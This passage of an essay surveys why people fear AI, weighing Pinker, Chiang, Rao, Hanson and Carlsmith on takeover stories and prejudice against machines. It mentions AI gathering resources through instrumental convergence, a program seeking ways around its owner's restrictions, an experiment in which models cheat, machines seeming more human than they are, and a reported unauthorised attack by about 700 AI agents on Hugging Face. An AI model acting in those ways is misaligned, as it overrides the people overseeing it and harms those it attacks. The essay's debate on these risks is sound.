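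Fear of catastrophe is common too. *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* quotes a 2023 YouGov survey of 20,810 American adults in which 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Responses did not seem to differ meaningfully by region, sex or political party. The similarity between parties counts a little against the idea that a general distrust of outsiders causes the fear. Supporters of the two main parties disagree sharply about immigration, so if the same distrust caused both attitudes, one might expect them to disagree about AI as well. Hanson could reply that partiality towards humans is separate from partiality towards one's own nation.

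Polls are limited evidence of why people fear AI, because the people who write them usually choose which fears to list, and respondents may not know their own motives. Levin's explanation is about feelings that people don't notice, so it could be true even if nobody reports them. But this also makes it hard to test, because almost any answer people gave would be consistent with it. The polls do show that many fears of AI would make sense to someone who had no opinion about machine minds.

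### Human ambition, capitalism and ghosts

Other critics of the fear think that people imagine AI as too human. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2015 that AI takeover stories project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Humans evolved by competing with one another, so some of us want to dominate, but a designed intelligence need not want to. This is nearly the opposite of Hanson's view that we exaggerate how alien AI will be.

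Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* argues that signs of an unknown mind make us nervous because our ancestors had good reason to fear strangers, and that we then assume this mind wants what human enemies want. The essay applies this to aliens, who in popular stories cross interstellar space to plunder our resources, and to ghosts. Ghosts supposedly keep their memory and speech but become psychopathic, although they need nothing and nobody can injure them. Intelligence and aggression do not go together, since pandas are much cleverer than wasps but less aggressive. People have bred dogs to be both usefully clever and tame, and the essay expects developers to do the same with AI.

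This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence brings a desire for power. It doesn't answer the argument from instrumental convergence, in which a machine gathers resources because they are useful for almost any goal. Even a machine with a placid temperament could do this. The comparison with dogs also assumes that developers will get the character they intend, which Monte MacDiarmid's experiment with cheating gives some reason to doubt.

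The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has a more political explanation. He said in a 2021 interview that most fears about AI are "best understood as fears about capitalism", meaning fears of how companies will use technology against people. In a 2017 essay, he discussed Elon Musk's story of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang observed that technology companies already pursue one goal regardless of the damage, so an entity that behaves this way is not alien. He suspected that their executives imagine a superintelligence as being like their own firms.

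Chiang's explanation fits the polls on jobs well. Hanson is much fonder of markets, but his account of who would gain and lose from sudden automation describes the same worry. Chiang's explanation works less well for the fear of losing control of a system that belongs to a government or a university. And even if companies did inspire the story of the strawberries, a real machine could still behave that way. As a reader of another essay on AI fears wrote, imaginary AGIs are monsters modelled on "relentless amoral capitalism", but they could be real dangers too.

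The essay he was responding to, Venkatesh Rao's *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, goes further than either Pinker or Chiang. Rao accepts that AI can cause accidents, as bridges and chemical plants can, and that engineers should manage the risk in the usual way. He objects only to "special" fears, in which AI becomes a superintelligent being with inscrutable purposes. He argues that these fears come from taking vague human traits such as "intelligence" or "intention" and imagining more of them. In his account, people see that a program can plan many moves ahead in a board game and conclude that extending this ability would lead to a godlike general intelligence. He says that by that standard a printed bus timetable, which sets out a thousand moves, is cleverer than anyone who can't memorise it.

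Rao thinks one can speak meaningfully of a machine's superhuman purposes only if there is something it is like to be that machine. A child acquires a point of view by living in a world it can see and touch, and by learning to tell itself apart from that world. A language model gets only text and pictures from the internet, so he doubts that it has a point of view. He allows that a machine with a body might acquire one, but thinks a distinctive danger from such machines is about as likely as ghosts turning out to be real.

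Rao's warning about vague words is useful, but he doesn't show that a machine needs a point of view to be dangerous in a new way. It is meaningful to say that a chess engine looks for moves that beat its opponent, though few people believe the engine experiences anything. A program that looked equally hard for ways around its owner's restrictions would be a problem that bridges do not pose, whether or not it experienced anything. Another reader asked Rao whether he thought that nobody would build robots that could plan, invent and recover from failure as people do, that such robots would never want to harm us, or that they would be unable to. The special fears about AI are misplaced only if at least one of these is true, and Rao doesn't establish any of them in his essay.

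### Carlsmith's reply to Hanson

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined Hanson's accusation in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He partly sympathizes with it, because people who fear AI do fear something different from themselves and want to control it. He also worries that humanity will treat digital minds horribly. But he denies that the people most afraid of AI are simply prejudiced against silicon. Yudkowsky and others like him are generally willing to care about the welfare of a machine that can feel.

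Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument in three steps:

1. People who worry about AI fear future machines more than future humans, because they expect machines to be likelier to kill people, overthrow governments or fill the future with things of no value.
2. These expectations are false.
3. So the greater fear of machines is an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

In this form, the argument depends almost entirely on its second step. Hanson has to show that machines would be no more dangerous than people before he can call the fear a prejudice, so he cannot use the charge of prejudice to show that machines are safe. Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, who differs from you in that he likes murder. If Bob is about to become powerful, it is reasonable to be afraid and to try to stop him from killing your children. People have often mistaken harmless differences for dangerous ones, and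 Carlsmith thinks we should be very wary of doing so again, but he says that tolerance has always had limits.

Carlsmith thinks Hanson gives too little support for the second step. Hanson expects AI systems to resemble us because developers will design them to do jobs that people do now. Carlsmith answers that a machine could fit into an office without sharing its colleagues' values. Hanson also relies on law and social pressure to keep machines peaceful, as they do people. This works while those who enforce the law are stronger than those who might break it, and Carlsmith doubts it would still work if machines held most of the power.

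Hanson has another argument for the second step, which is that future humans will be stranger than we suppose. Human values have changed enormously since ancient Greece, and he thinks reasoned argument had little to do with it. Even without AI, our distant descendants might have values that would horrify us, and they would still displace us, so he questions why we should single out machines. Carlsmith thinks this is Hanson's most interesting challenge, and admits some discomfort about trying to control what later generations will value. But if Hanson is right about the facts, we have reason to worry about future humans as well, and no less reason to worry about machines.

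Carlsmith points out that almost any creature is glad to have the values it has, so it is not enough to answer that we are glad the Greeks did not fix ours. Beings that wanted as much suffering as possible would be equally glad that we had not interfered with their values. He suggests asking instead whether the Greeks would approve of us if they understood our reasons. Perhaps Aristotle, who defended slavery, would come to agree that it was wrong. If so, reason did play a part in the change, and Hanson's comparison is less worrying than it seems.

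A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought he had overlooked part of the accusation. People who are prejudiced against a group tend to imagine its members are all alike and act together, and stories of an AI takeover often assume the machines will unite against us. Clever people could gang up on everyone else, but they don't, because they have little sense of belonging to a common group. The commenter expected AI systems to be just as divided. This is a fair criticism of some stories, though one reply was that divided machines could be no better for people than united ones if they were badly aligned with human interests.

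Both sides were arguing about machines that did not yet exist, but people can now judge some AI systems by what they have done. METR reported that about 700 AI agents took part in an unauthorised attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. One can object to that attack as one would to a burglary, without having a view on whether the agents have minds or how strange those minds are.

People can have this kind of fear and still respect what they fear. In the first essay of his series, Carlsmith wishes that people could meet AI with more curiosity, as a possible "fellow creature" and not only as a tool or a rival. He describes a documentary about Craig Foster, a film-maker who visited a wild octopus every day until it reached out an arm and touched his hand, and another about Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and spent thirteen summers among them in Alaska. Treadwell refused to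 carry pepper spray or put an electric fence round his camp, and in 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. A man who helped clear the site said that Treadwell acted as if the bears were people in bear costumes.

Carlsmith faults Treadwell for assuming that the bears returned his affection, not for caring about them, since they probably have feelings and interests of their own. He expects this mistake to be easier to make with AI, because developers train it to seem human and it may have reasons to seem more human than it is. Foster could safely hold out his hand because the octopus was in no position to hurt him. Treadwell was in danger from the bears, but he could have stayed behind a fence without loving them any less.
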